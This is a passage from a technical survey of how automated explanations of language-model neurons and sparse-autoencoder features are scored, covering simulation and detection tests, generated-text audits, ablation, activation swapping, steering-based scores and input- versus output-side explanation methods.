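The first and last rows both involve broad explanations, but different scores reveal the problem. A model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing, which does not activate the feature. But 500 natural sentences may mention hardly any belts outside the expression, so the ratings look good. An explanation broad enough to fit many ordinary sentences also fails on natural text. Boggust and colleagues similarly distinguish clarity, which penalizes broad explanations but tolerates slightly narrow ones, from detection, fuzzing, responsiveness and purity, which do the reverse. An explanation needs to do well on both kinds of test before one can say its scope is roughly right.

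A high simulation score does not guarantee high clarity, responsiveness or purity. Puri and colleagues evaluated descriptions of 1,000 random neurons from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choi and colleagues had selected these descriptions by simulation score. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity.

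One neuron in that layer has a simulation score of 0.77 and a description that lists names such as "Bryson", "Bryony" and "Brianna". Names like these activate it, so clarity and responsiveness are good, but purity is close to zero because the neuron also responds to the word "is" in certain contexts and to some patterns in computer code. Puri and colleagues generated another description, about the word "is", which also covers only part of what the neuron responds to. It had lower clarity and responsiveness but much higher purity.

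Puri and colleagues attribute the poor purity to Choi and colleagues training their explainer on descriptions with high simulation scores. The comparison itself may account for part of it, because the two groups used different corpora. Choi and colleagues also described a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, whereas FADE samples sentences by the absolute size of the activation. Strong negative activations could therefore count against a description meant to cover only the positive ones.

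### When a larger SAE scores worse

On detection with random negatives, SAE features scored much higher than neurons, and larger SAEs scored higher than smaller ones. Puri and colleagues found a different pattern in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using one method to write all the explanations.

| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
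| SAE with 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The smaller SAE scores higher than the neurons on natural text but not on text written to match the explanation, and the larger SAE scores lower than the smaller one on all three measures. The explanations published on Neuronpedia show the same decline, with clarity falling from 0.43 to 0.29. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE divides concepts more finely, so a slightly inaccurate explanation that would still activate a feature in the smaller SAE fails to activate the corresponding feature in the larger one.

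But a feature can also fail to respond to text that it should respond to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate this failure from the effects of a faulty explanation by leaving the explanation out. GPT-4.1-mini reads 15 passages that activate a feature and writes ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. In early trials, adding an automated explanation to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, which Tian and colleagues attributed to explanations that were too general.

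In an SAE with a million features, most of the features tested had good sensitivity. But of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth. Poorly written passages do not seem to explain these failures. In a blind comparison, people judged 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature alongside others that had succeeded. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

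Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew. Some of the decline in clarity with size may therefore come from the features themselves, in which case a better explainer would not remove it. The estimate covers only part of each SAE, because Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare or that no longer responded to the shortened passages. This removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs.

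### Agents that test and revise

A model that writes text to test an explanation can also help improve it. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 revise its explanations using counterexamples, and later systems extended this into a longer cycle of experiments.

MAIA, an agent for image models by Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, gives GPT-4V tools for running experiments. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the model can look up the images that most activate a neuron, generate new images, edit existing ones and record the results before choosing its next experiment. For example, it could remove one object from a picture and check whether the activation drops, a more direct test than comparing two unrelated pictures.

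The evaluation of MAIA also uses generated images. It compares an explanation from MAIA with one from an older method called MILAN and one from a person with the same tools. For each explanation, GPT-4 writes seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven neutral ones. A separate GPT-4 instance then reads each explanation and picks, from all 42 prompts, the seven most likely and the seven least likely to activate the neuron. A good explanation leads to high activations on images from the first seven and low activations on images from the last seven. Because the prompts are pooled, each explanation is also tested on prompts written from the other two, so its own wording does not determine the whole test.

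*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar agent for SAE features. GPT-5 proposes four explanations from the ten examples that activate a feature most strongly, writes text to test each one, reads the resulting activations and then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation. Neuronpedia had described one feature as responding to English contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". Neuronpedia linked another feature to synchronisation between threads in a program. SAGE confirmed that locks in Python, C++ and Java code activated it and that the sentence "He turned the lock on the door" did not. Random passages would rarely have included these near misses.

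Han and colleagues compared explanations from SAGE and Neuronpedia's method on 40 features from each of three models. Averaged over the 12 layers they report, generative accuracy, which measures how reliably text written from an explanation activates the feature, was 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method and 0.59 for SAGE. Predictive accuracy on held-out data rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71. GPT-5 wrote both sets of explanations, but only SAGE could revise them after seeing how the feature responded to written text. Generative accuracy measures nearly the same thing, so the smaller gain in predictive accuracy is better evidence that the explanations improved in general.

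Counterexamples can also come from existing text. Ma and colleagues, for example, use close negative sentences. They also split an explanation into separate components, so that it can cover a feature with several meanings, and refine it step by step through a tree of alternatives. They report that both the component format and the tree improved the explanations. McCann notes that such negatives are non-activating texts that were not chosen for activating a specific neighbouring feature, so they do not test whether several features share an explanation.

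In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seemed to represent reasoning because they were more active on reasoning text than on other text. Such features might respond only to cues that tend to accompany reasoning, so the researchers inserted tokens into text to see whether these alone would activate the features, and had a language model construct counterexamples. They rejected the reasoning explanation for every feature they examined.

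### Few sentences and shared blind spots

Most written tests are small, usually 5 to 20 samples according to Puri and colleagues. If a neuron is active on 64% of 20 samples, the 95% confidence interval extends about 21 percentage points either way. This makes the score of a single explanation very uncertain, though it hardly matters for an average over 300 neurons. Puri and colleagues also say that many samples follow a rigid sentence pattern or revolve around particular tokens, which makes them less useful for abstract concepts.

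The effective size can be even smaller if the sentences resemble one another. Tian and colleagues checked how often two passages for the same feature shared a run of at least two tokens ending at the activating token. This happened in 27.9% of pairs written by GPT-4.1-mini and 18.0% of pairs from the corpus. GPT-4.1-mini generated all ten passages in one request, which gave more variety than separate requests.

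More sentences would not help if they all followed the same pattern. If a model nearly always wrote "on" before a day, its sentences would activate the neuron that responded to days of the week after "on", and the explanation "days of the week" would seem almost perfect. The audit revealed the error only because some of GPT-3.5's sentences put the day elsewhere, as in "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery" shopping. The same risk affects agents such as SAGE, in which GPT-5 proposes the explanations, designs the tests and interprets the results, because GPT-5 is unlikely to test for an alternative explanation that it failed to propose.

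Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature that encodes a concept only in English. A model may describe this feature without mentioning the language, but mention it for a similar feature that works only in, say, German. If the writer then produces only English passages, they will all activate the English feature, and the explanation will get a perfect clarity score even though the test included no other language.

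## Scores based on changing the neuron or feature inside the model

A neuron's activations can carry information that the rest of the model does not use. Simulation, detection and the scores based on written text cannot reveal this, because they only compare an explanation with recorded activations. Intervention scores are based on how the model's output changes when researchers change the activation.

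### Encoded and used information

Suppose two copies of a model are identical except that, in the second, every weight that passes a certain neuron's activation to later layers is zero. The neuron has the same activations on any given text in both copies, so an explanation of it gets the same simulation or detection score in both. But changing the neuron's activation can affect the output only in the first copy. In this artificial case, one could also see the difference in the weights. In a real model, later layers may amplify, cancel or not respond to what a neuron adds, so one has to change the activation to find out its effect.

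Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same. The model they studied, the multilingual M-BERT, represents each word with 768 numbers. They used three methods to rank these numbers by how much they seemed to matter for a grammatical attribute such as tense or gender. To test each ranking, they first used a small classifier to predict the attribute from the top-ranked numbers alone. They then altered those numbers and measured how M-BERT's predictions changed with respect to the attribute. One method ranked numbers by how much their averages differed between, say, past and present tense. It did not excel in the first test, but M-BERT used the numbers it picked more than those picked by the other two methods, which were built on classifiers.

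### Replacing the activations with simulated ones

Bills and colleagues compute their ablation score by running the subject model with a neuron's simulated activations in place of the true ones. If the explanation is good, the model's output should hardly change.

Measuring the change requires a distance between two sets of next-token probabilities, P and Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

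KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) × log[P(t) / Q(t)]

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens t. It is 0 when P and Q are identical. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a symmetrical version, which compares each of them with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Atkinson and Feucht give the score as

ablation score = 1 − (average JSD between the output with simulated activations and the normal output) / (average JSD between the output with the neuron fixed at its mean and the normal output)

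Suppose that fixing the neuron at its mean changes the output by an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.010, and replacing its activations with the simulated ones changes it by 0.004. The score is 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6. A perfect simulation scores 1, one no better than always predicting the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Fixing the neuron at its mean is called mean ablation. It removes only the information that varies from one input to another and keeps whatever is constant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares it with the simpler method of setting the neuron to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value and can put the model in a state it never normally enters.

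The ablation score, unlike the correlation, depends on the scale of the simulated activations, so the simulation s is converted to c × s + d before it goes into the model. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that Bills and colleagues calculated c and d from the correlation between predicted and true activations. This image study instead searched for the values that gave the best ablation score, which raised the scores noticeably but took more compute.

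On randomly drawn text, most of OpenAI's explanations had ablation scores very close to 0. The image study found the same pattern in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Existing methods averaged at most about 0.02, and the study's own method, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, averaged 0.07. The same explanations had a much higher average correlation of 0.38.

Most of this gap is arithmetic. With the best scaling, the typical error left in the simulated activations is √(1 − r²) times the error from always predicting the mean, where r is the correlation. The image study measured the absolute change in the classifier's loss. If that change is proportional to the error, the score is about

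1 − √(1 − r²)

which is 0.07 for r = 0.38. JSD grows roughly with the square of a small error, so for language models the same reasoning gives a score of about r². A correlation of 0.15 would then correspond to an ablation score of 0.02, and one of 0.8 to 0.64. The image study did find a clear quadratic relation between the two scores, which supports OpenAI's use of correlation as a cheaper substitute.

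But if correlation predicts the ablation score this well, the ablation score adds little information about what the neuron does. For OpenAI's neuron that activates on periods, a perfect simulation scores 1 whether the neuron promotes capital letters or helps the model count sentences. The score tests a description of the neuron's inputs, giving more weight to errors that affect the output, but it does not test any claim about what that effect is. It is also unreliable for a neuron that barely affects the output, because it is then a ratio of two tiny numbers.

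Because of this weighting, an explanation of only the strongest activations may miss most of the effect. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* set each of ResNet-50's neurons to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss on every image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, the top 10% for 31% and the top half for 77%. These figures probably understate the role of strong activations somewhat, because setting a neuron to zero also removes its constant level, which affects every image. They also don't carry over to SAE features, because setting a feature to zero has no effect on tokens where it is already zero.

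### Swapping a value between two prompts

To test the effect itself, one needs a task in which the explanation predicts a particular change in the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* builds such tasks from templates like "The year after Y is". Suppose a neuron's explanation is "years". The researchers run GPT-2 XL on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation. They then run it on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to the recorded value. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses for this task, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024. The condition is

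output(base prompt, neuron set to its source value) = output(source prompt)

and the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of prompt pairs for which it holds. Unlike most steering, the swap uses a value that the neuron really takes on a similar prompt.

Concepts in these layers tend to be spread over many neurons, so the researchers also swapped neurons in groups. For IIA@K, they ranked the neurons by how confidently a method assigned the concept to them and swapped the top K percent at once, with K ranging from 1 to 100. They compared a ranking based on the scores of GPT-4's explanations with a random ranking and with one that started with the neurons that had high activations on the relevant words in the test prompts and low activations on the other words.

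They chose six concepts and two tasks for each:

| Concept | Share of GPT-2 XL explanations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres; say whether one year is before or after another |
| Verbs | 9% | Put a verb in the past tense; continue a pattern of verbs with or without objects |
| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital; name a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose "he" or "she"; name the office a politician held |
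| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choose a tense to fit the time; name the next day |
| Plurals | 0.1% | Choose "was" or "were"; choose a matching pronoun |

Each task used 256 pairs, made from at least 30 words or phrases on which GPT-2 XL gave the right answer without intervention. In the first 24 layers, the researchers swapped activations at the word that expressed the concept, and in later layers, at the last token of the prompt.

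Using GPT-4's explanations to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random on most tasks, and far worse than choosing by activation correlation. Only the explanations about numbers beat random choice, and even those did far worse than activation correlation. Swapping a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour in the predicted way on any task tested.

The single-neuron result is weak evidence against the explanations. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each layer, and when one of them takes its value for the year 2000, the others keep their values for 2023. Even with the correlation ranking, the researchers had to swap the top 20% of the first layer's neurons, about 1,280, to get 80% of the effect. In the middle and later layers, swapping all the neurons had an effect only when they did it in several consecutive layers. This test would not show that an explanation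 was right if its neuron contributed only a thousandth of the result.

An explanation may also fail because the task is the wrong one. Two neurons might both have the explanation "numerical values", although one in the first layer detects numbers and one in a middle layer compares them. The researchers accept that they can never rule out that an explanation would succeed on a task they haven't tried. They consider one success strong evidence for an explanation, while each failure only lowers their confidence in it.

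The comparison between rankings avoids much of this difficulty. All three rankings were tested on the same tasks, and the correlation ranking did well, so the tasks could detect causally important neurons. That makes the poor result for GPT-4's explanations more informative than it would be without the comparison. However, the correlation ranking had an advantage because it used activations on the test prompts themselves. The explanation ranking also had too few suitable neurons for the rarer concepts. If 0.1% of explanations mention plurals, an average layer has about six such neurons, but the top 1% contains 64. Most of the neurons swapped for that concept would then have had explanations about something else. This may explain why the one exception was numbers, the concept with the most explanations.

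### Why removing a feature often does nothing

Intervening on a single SAE feature can also fail because other features carry the same information, even though SAEs were meant to gather a concept into one feature. In a preliminary check, *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that removing one feature rarely changed a behaviour that the researchers already knew was connected with it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three features that point in nearly unrelated directions. The model kept working when they suppressed any one of them, but when they suppressed all three at the same strength, its answers to unrelated control tasks collapsed into placeholder text. Testing each feature separately would have suggested that none of them mattered. Suppressing three features also disturbs the model more than suppressing one, which is a reason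 to include matched random directions as a control, as their tests do.

Steering avoids the problem of redundancy by adding a signal. When researchers push the model's activations along a feature's direction, other features with the same role do not hide the effect. However, the push may put the model into states that never arise in ordinary text, and researchers have to decide how hard to push. *Many Are My Names* sets the strength from each feature's highest activation and describes this as a convention that keeps the resulting text readable.

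### Steering at a fixed strength

Paulo and colleagues used steering to score explanations of a feature's effect. For each feature, they drew 40 prompts from passages with both strong and weak activations, and cut each prompt off at the first token on which the feature was active. They gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, ten of these prompts with lists of the next tokens whose probability rose most when they steered the feature. The explainer used these lists to write a short explanation, such as "numbers".

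The other 30 prompts were for scoring. The subject model continued each one by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature's direction added at every position from the end of the prompt onwards. A judge then read a continuation, followed by the start of a sentence saying that the passage contains an amplified amount of something. The score depends on the probability p with which the judge completes that sentence with the explanation:

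intervention score = average of [log p(explanation | steered text) − log p(explanation | normal text)]

Suppose the log-probability of "fruits and vegetables" is −14 after the normal continuation and −11 after the steered one. The difference is 3, so the steered text makes the explanation about 20 times as probable. As in surprisal scoring, the subtraction corrects for how probable the explanation is anyway.

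A strong enough push would give almost any direction a high score. Suppose steering raises the probability of one word from 1% to 90% at every step. The continuation then consists mostly of that word, and both the explainer and the judge can easily name it, even if the direction was random and the word means nothing to the model's normal workings. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at the same strength, which they define as

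strength = average of KL(steered next-token probabilities ‖ normal next-token probabilities)

If steering raises one word's probability from 1% to 10% and lowers all the others in proportion, the KL divergence is 0.14. Raising it to 90% gives 3.8. For each feature, Paulo and colleagues adjusted the steering strength until the KL divergence was within about 10% of a chosen value. Two features with equal divergence change the model's predictions by the same total amount, so a difference in score reflects how easy the change is to describe. A feature that promotes words about reputation scores higher than one that slightly promotes hundreds of unrelated words.

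A feature with little influence on the output needs a much larger increase in activation to reach the same KL divergence, perhaps far above any activation it has in real text. The score therefore reflects the feature's effect at that artificial activation, and its effect in normal use may be much smaller.

Paulo and colleagues ran two controls on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. In the first, they replaced the trained SAE with a random one, which had 131,072 randomly chosen directions and kept the 50 most active at each token. If any direction looked interpretable at the chosen strength, explanations of these random features would have scored as well as explanations of the real ones. In the second, they kept the real features but shuffled their explanations, to test whether steered text makes the judge more willing to accept any explanation. The real features with their own explanations scored higher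 than both controls, and their advantage over random features grew with stronger steering.

These controls are good evidence that the score measures something about trained features, but they validate the average score, not the score of each explanation. A shuffled explanation is usually about something very different, so an explanation can beat it without being precise. If a feature promotes words about apples and pears, "fruits and vegetables" would easily beat a shuffled explanation about legal terms, even though the feature doesn't promote words about vegetables.

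A low score is also hard to interpret. Scores were low in early layers and rose in later ones, probably because later layers are closer to the output. An early feature may have an important effect that appears only after more than eight tokens, or only in combination with other features. Random features stayed uninterpretable even in late layers, so closeness to the output alone does not produce a high score. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, which suggests that at least some features that seem meaningless from their inputs have a clear effect.

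The effect of steering can also change with its strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied features labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because the passages that activated them most were ones in which a model points out that it is an AI. Under steering, the text switched to a contemplative voice in Qwen3-1.7B and to a collective "we" in Gemma 2 2B. A test at a single strength could have confirmed or contradicted the label, depending on the strength chosen.

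The choice of prompts also matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering effects vary between prompts and sometimes run opposite to the intended direction. An average near zero could therefore hide strong effects that cancel out. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that explanations based on steering are often hard to falsify. If the intervention fails in a new context, one can always reply that the feature has a different function there. An explanation would be easier to test if it specified the contexts in which the effect should appear.

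### The largest rise in concept-related text

Faithfulness, the fourth score in FADE, drops the judge's log-probabilities and counts how often the concept turns up in steered text, much as a 2025 steering test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues does. Puri and colleagues take 50 random sentences from a corpus and let the subject model continue each for 30 tokens. They repeat this with seven factors: −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 and 50. For a neuron, they multiply its activation at each token by the factor. For an SAE feature, which is usually at zero, they multiply the highest activation they found in the corpus and use the result. GPT-4o-mini then rates whether each continuation expresses the concept. The score is

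faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

where R₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the factor is 0, and R_max is the largest share for any factor. If 2 of the 50 continuations express it at factor 0 and 10 do at the best factor, faithfulness is (0.20 − 0.04) / 0.96, or 0.17.

The negative factors allow for concepts encoded in negative activations. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found that ignoring the sign can spoil an experiment. In its toy model with known features, the matching procedure correctly treated a direction and its exact opposite as equally good matches. But the first version of the steering code always pushed in the positive direction, which was the wrong way for a feature that the SAE had learned in reverse.

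SAE features in Gemma 2 2B averaged a faithfulness of 0.17 in the smaller SAE and 0.15 in the larger one. Neurons averaged between 0.009 and 0.025, depending on the layer. The neuron scores are low enough that they could be due to chance. Even if steering had no effect, some continuations might still express the concept. If one in 200 did, picking the best of six factors, with 50 independent continuations per factor, would give an average score of about 0.015.

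The gap between neurons and SAE features is also partly due to the test. It multiplies a neuron's activation by 50, which leaves it near zero if it was near zero on a random sentence, but it sets a feature to 50 times its highest recorded value. Unlike Paulo and colleagues, Puri and colleagues did not match the strength of the interventions, so their comparison does not establish that neurons have less influence over concepts than features.

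At 50 times its peak, a feature may well make the model repeat one word. Puri and colleagues did not check whether the steered text was grammatical or meaningful, so a continuation that repeats "pizza" 30 times can count as a success for the explanation "pizza". The score uses the factor that gives the best result, so repetition at a single factor is enough to make it high. Running the same test on random directions would show how often this happens.

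Better descriptions of a feature's inputs did not raise faithfulness. When Puri and colleagues gave the explainer 20 solved examples instead of none, clarity rose from 0.53 to 0.61, while faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. The highest average, 0.29, came from listing the ten words that a feature's direction promotes most, versus 0.21 for the other methods in that comparison.

The test can miss real effects. If a neuron suppresses a concept that is already rare in random continuations, there is almost nothing left to suppress, and the formula counts only increases. To save compute, Puri and colleagues also tested only features whose descriptions scored at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness. This filter could exclude a feature like the one Paulo and colleagues found for reputation, which has an obvious effect but no simple pattern in its inputs.

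## Why input-side and output-side explanations score differently

Puri and colleagues found that better descriptions of a feature's inputs did not raise its faithfulness score. The text that activates a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output depend on different weights and layers, so a phrase that describes one may not describe the other.

### Separate weights for detecting and writing

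An SAE feature has two sets of weights. The encoder weights, e, determine when it is active:

f = σ(x · e + c)

where x is the layer's list of activations, c is a constant and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. The decoder direction, d, determines what the feature adds to the reconstructed layer, which is f × d. Nothing in the SAE's training requires one phrase to fit both the texts that activate the feature and the words it promotes. Neurons also have separate incoming and outgoing weights.

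In practice, e and d often point in similar directions, as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) found for Gemma 2. The input-side and output-side explanations can still differ, because the layers before the SAE determine which texts produce that direction and the layers after it determine how it affects the next word.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. The explanation "business competition" would predict the feature's activations fairly well but its effect badly, and "war" would do the reverse. Phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two topics.

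The "reputation" feature that Paulo and colleagues found in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B is a similar case. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The feature is active where a word about reputation is likely to come next, for example after "the scandal damaged the company's". An explainer given only such passages has to infer what the subject model was about to write, whereas one given the words the feature promotes only has to recognize that they are related. Paulo and colleagues expect this inference to be especially hard when a capable subject model is doing something difficult.

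### MaxAct, VocabProj and TokenChange

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared one input-side method with two output-side methods. GPT-4o mini wrote all the explanations, so the methods differed mainly in the evidence it was given.

MaxAct is the usual method, in which the explainer reads the passages that activate a feature most, here the top five.

VocabProj needs no passages. In its last step, a language model multiplies its activations by the unembedding matrix, W_U, to get a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next. VocabProj applies this step directly to the feature's direction, v:

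w = W_U × LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before the last step, and w contains one score per token. The explainer reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and looks for a theme. The calculation leaves out every layer between the feature and the output, so it doesn't capture any effect that depends on those layers.

TokenChange measures a feature's effect on the subject model's output. It runs the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens, once normally and once with the feature held at a high value, and averages the change in each vocabulary token's logit. The explainer then receives the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest.

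Both output-side methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, take far less compute than MaxAct. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that for all the MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj needs about 140 times less and TokenChange about 400 times less, even if MaxAct searches only 25,000 short passages.

They also combined the methods in two ways, by giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once and asking for a single explanation, and by joining the finished explanations.

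### A test for each side

For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads an explanation and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A sentence's activation is the feature's highest activation at any of its tokens. The explanation passes if the first five sentences have a higher average activation than the other five.

For the output test, the subject model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four steering strengths, which gives 12 short texts for the feature. The researchers set the strengths by KL divergence, as in Paulo and colleagues' intervention score, using values of 0.25 and 0.5 and steering the feature both up and down. Two randomly chosen features provide 12 texts each for comparison. GPT-4o mini then reads the explanation and picks which of the three sets matches it, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

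The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed each test, with the input test first. The 95% confidence intervals extend 1 to 3 points either way. "Residual" means the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. MLP SAEs decompose the output of a single MLP block.

| Subject model and features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All evidence combined | All explanations joined |
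|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual SAEs | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAEs | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 31.6 / 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAEs | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAEs | 56.4 / 49.6 | 20.2 / 48.2 | 25.4 / 53.1 | 62.7 / 51.6 | 39.1 / 55.5 |
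| GPT-2 small, residual SAEs | 44.4 / 44.1 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 42.4 / 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP SAEs | 39.7 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 6.1 / 36.5 | 50.2 / 37.1 | 24.4 / 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

MaxAct beat both output-side methods on every input test, by 6.5 to 36 points. On the output test, the order reversed only in some cases, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues say it reversed for all models and feature types. The better output-side method beat MaxAct by 5 to 9 points in Gemma and for Llama's neurons. For Llama's residual SAEs, MaxAct scored about the same as TokenChange and clearly beat VocabProj. In GPT-2's residual stream, all three methods scored about the same.

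Combining evidence generally worked best. In Gemma's residual stream, explanations based on all the evidence scored 10 points higher than MaxAct alone on the input test and 8 points higher than VocabProj alone on the output test. Llama's neurons were the main exception. Transluce's descriptions, which Choi and colleagues had selected by simulation score, passed the input test 89.8% of the time, more than any combination. On the output test, they passed only 39.0% of the time, and VocabProj did best.

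Correcting for guessing lowers the scores. If the judge either recognises the right set or picks at random, a pass rate of s means that it recognised the set in (s − ⅓) / (1 − ⅓) of cases. For Gemma's residual features, that share is 24% with MaxAct and 50% with the joined explanations. For Llama's neurons, it is 5% with MaxAct and 19% with VocabProj, so even the best explanations leave the effect of most neurons unidentified.

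Chance also makes it hard to compare neurons with SAE features on the input test. When an explanation is irrelevant, an SAE feature usually has zero activation on all ten sentences, so the two averages are equal and the explanation fails. A neuron's activations are rarely exactly zero, so an irrelevant explanation should pass about half the time. This difference probably accounts for much of the neurons' apparent advantage on this test.

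Llama's residual features show another limit of the input test. MaxAct explanations passed it only 30% of the time, yet the judge used the same explanations to pick the right steered texts 72% of the time, so they must often have named the right subject. The features may have failed to respond to Gemini's sentences. Tian and colleagues found the same failure with sentences modelled on a feature's own examples.

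### How the two explanations relate

Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared the MaxAct and VocabProj explanations of 100 Gemma features, half from MLP layers and half from the residual stream.

| Relation | Share | MaxAct's explanation in one example | VocabProj's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and fantasy | Genres of storytelling, especially dramatic and suspenseful ones |
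| Composition: each covers a different aspect, and together they describe the feature better | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction: VocabProj's is more general | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different: no clear relation | 13% | Notable places, organisations and events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

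The analysis included only explanations that had passed both the input and the output test. An input-side explanation that also predicts the feature's effect is more likely than most to agree with the output-side one, so the share of unrelated pairs among all features is probably higher than 13%. Assigning pairs to categories also requires judgement. For example, news reports mention both political events and units of time, but the two don't obviously form a whole.

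Output-side explanations can also help find what activates a feature. MaxAct cannot explain a "dead" feature, which is one that is never active in the text researchers have searched. Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 SAEs are dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried about 1,600 prompts on each of 1,850 of these features. Some prompts were sentences that Gemini wrote from the output-side explanations, and the rest were random combinations of the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange identified. In the residual stream, 62% of the dead features became active on at least one prompt, compared with 9.1% in MLP layers.

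In one case, VocabProj suggested that a feature concerned games and players. A line about "player agency" and branching narratives activated it, and steering made the model write about game updates and bowling with friends. Most revivals used less natural prompts. In 73% of them, the successful prompt was a start-of-text marker followed by a single token, and only 12% involved a sentence from Gemini. With 1,600 attempts per feature, some prompts might have worked by luck. Trying the same number of random tokens would show how much the explanations contributed.

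### Differences between early and late layers

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most according to the VocabProj calculation. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the token on the list that the model then ranks highest:

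output score = increase in (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both.

A feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Its token list consisted of forms of the word "primary", which also activated it. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". VocabProj would describe this feature's input correctly but its output wrongly. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its token list consisted of forms of "hair", and moderate steering produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

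Arad and colleagues found that few features have both high input scores and high output scores, but this follows partly from how they define the scores. A feature can score high on both only if the words that activate it are also the words it makes more likely to come next, and text seldom repeats a word immediately. A feature that was active on "San" and promoted "Francisco" would have an input score of zero, even though its input and output would both be easy to describe. The result shows that a feature's input and output words usually differ, but it doesn't show that no single explanation could cover them.

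The output score is still useful for choosing features to steer with. On AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, the published scores for SAE steering of Gemma 2 9B were 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues reached 0.546 and 0.470 after filtering out features with low output scores. Part of this gain came from other differences in their setup, which scored 0.293 and 0.387 before the filtering.

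Liu and Deng also worked from weights alone, without passages or an explainer model. They used the encoder to calculate which input tokens should activate a feature, and the decoder to calculate which output tokens it should promote. The output calculation is the same as VocabProj's. They counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens.

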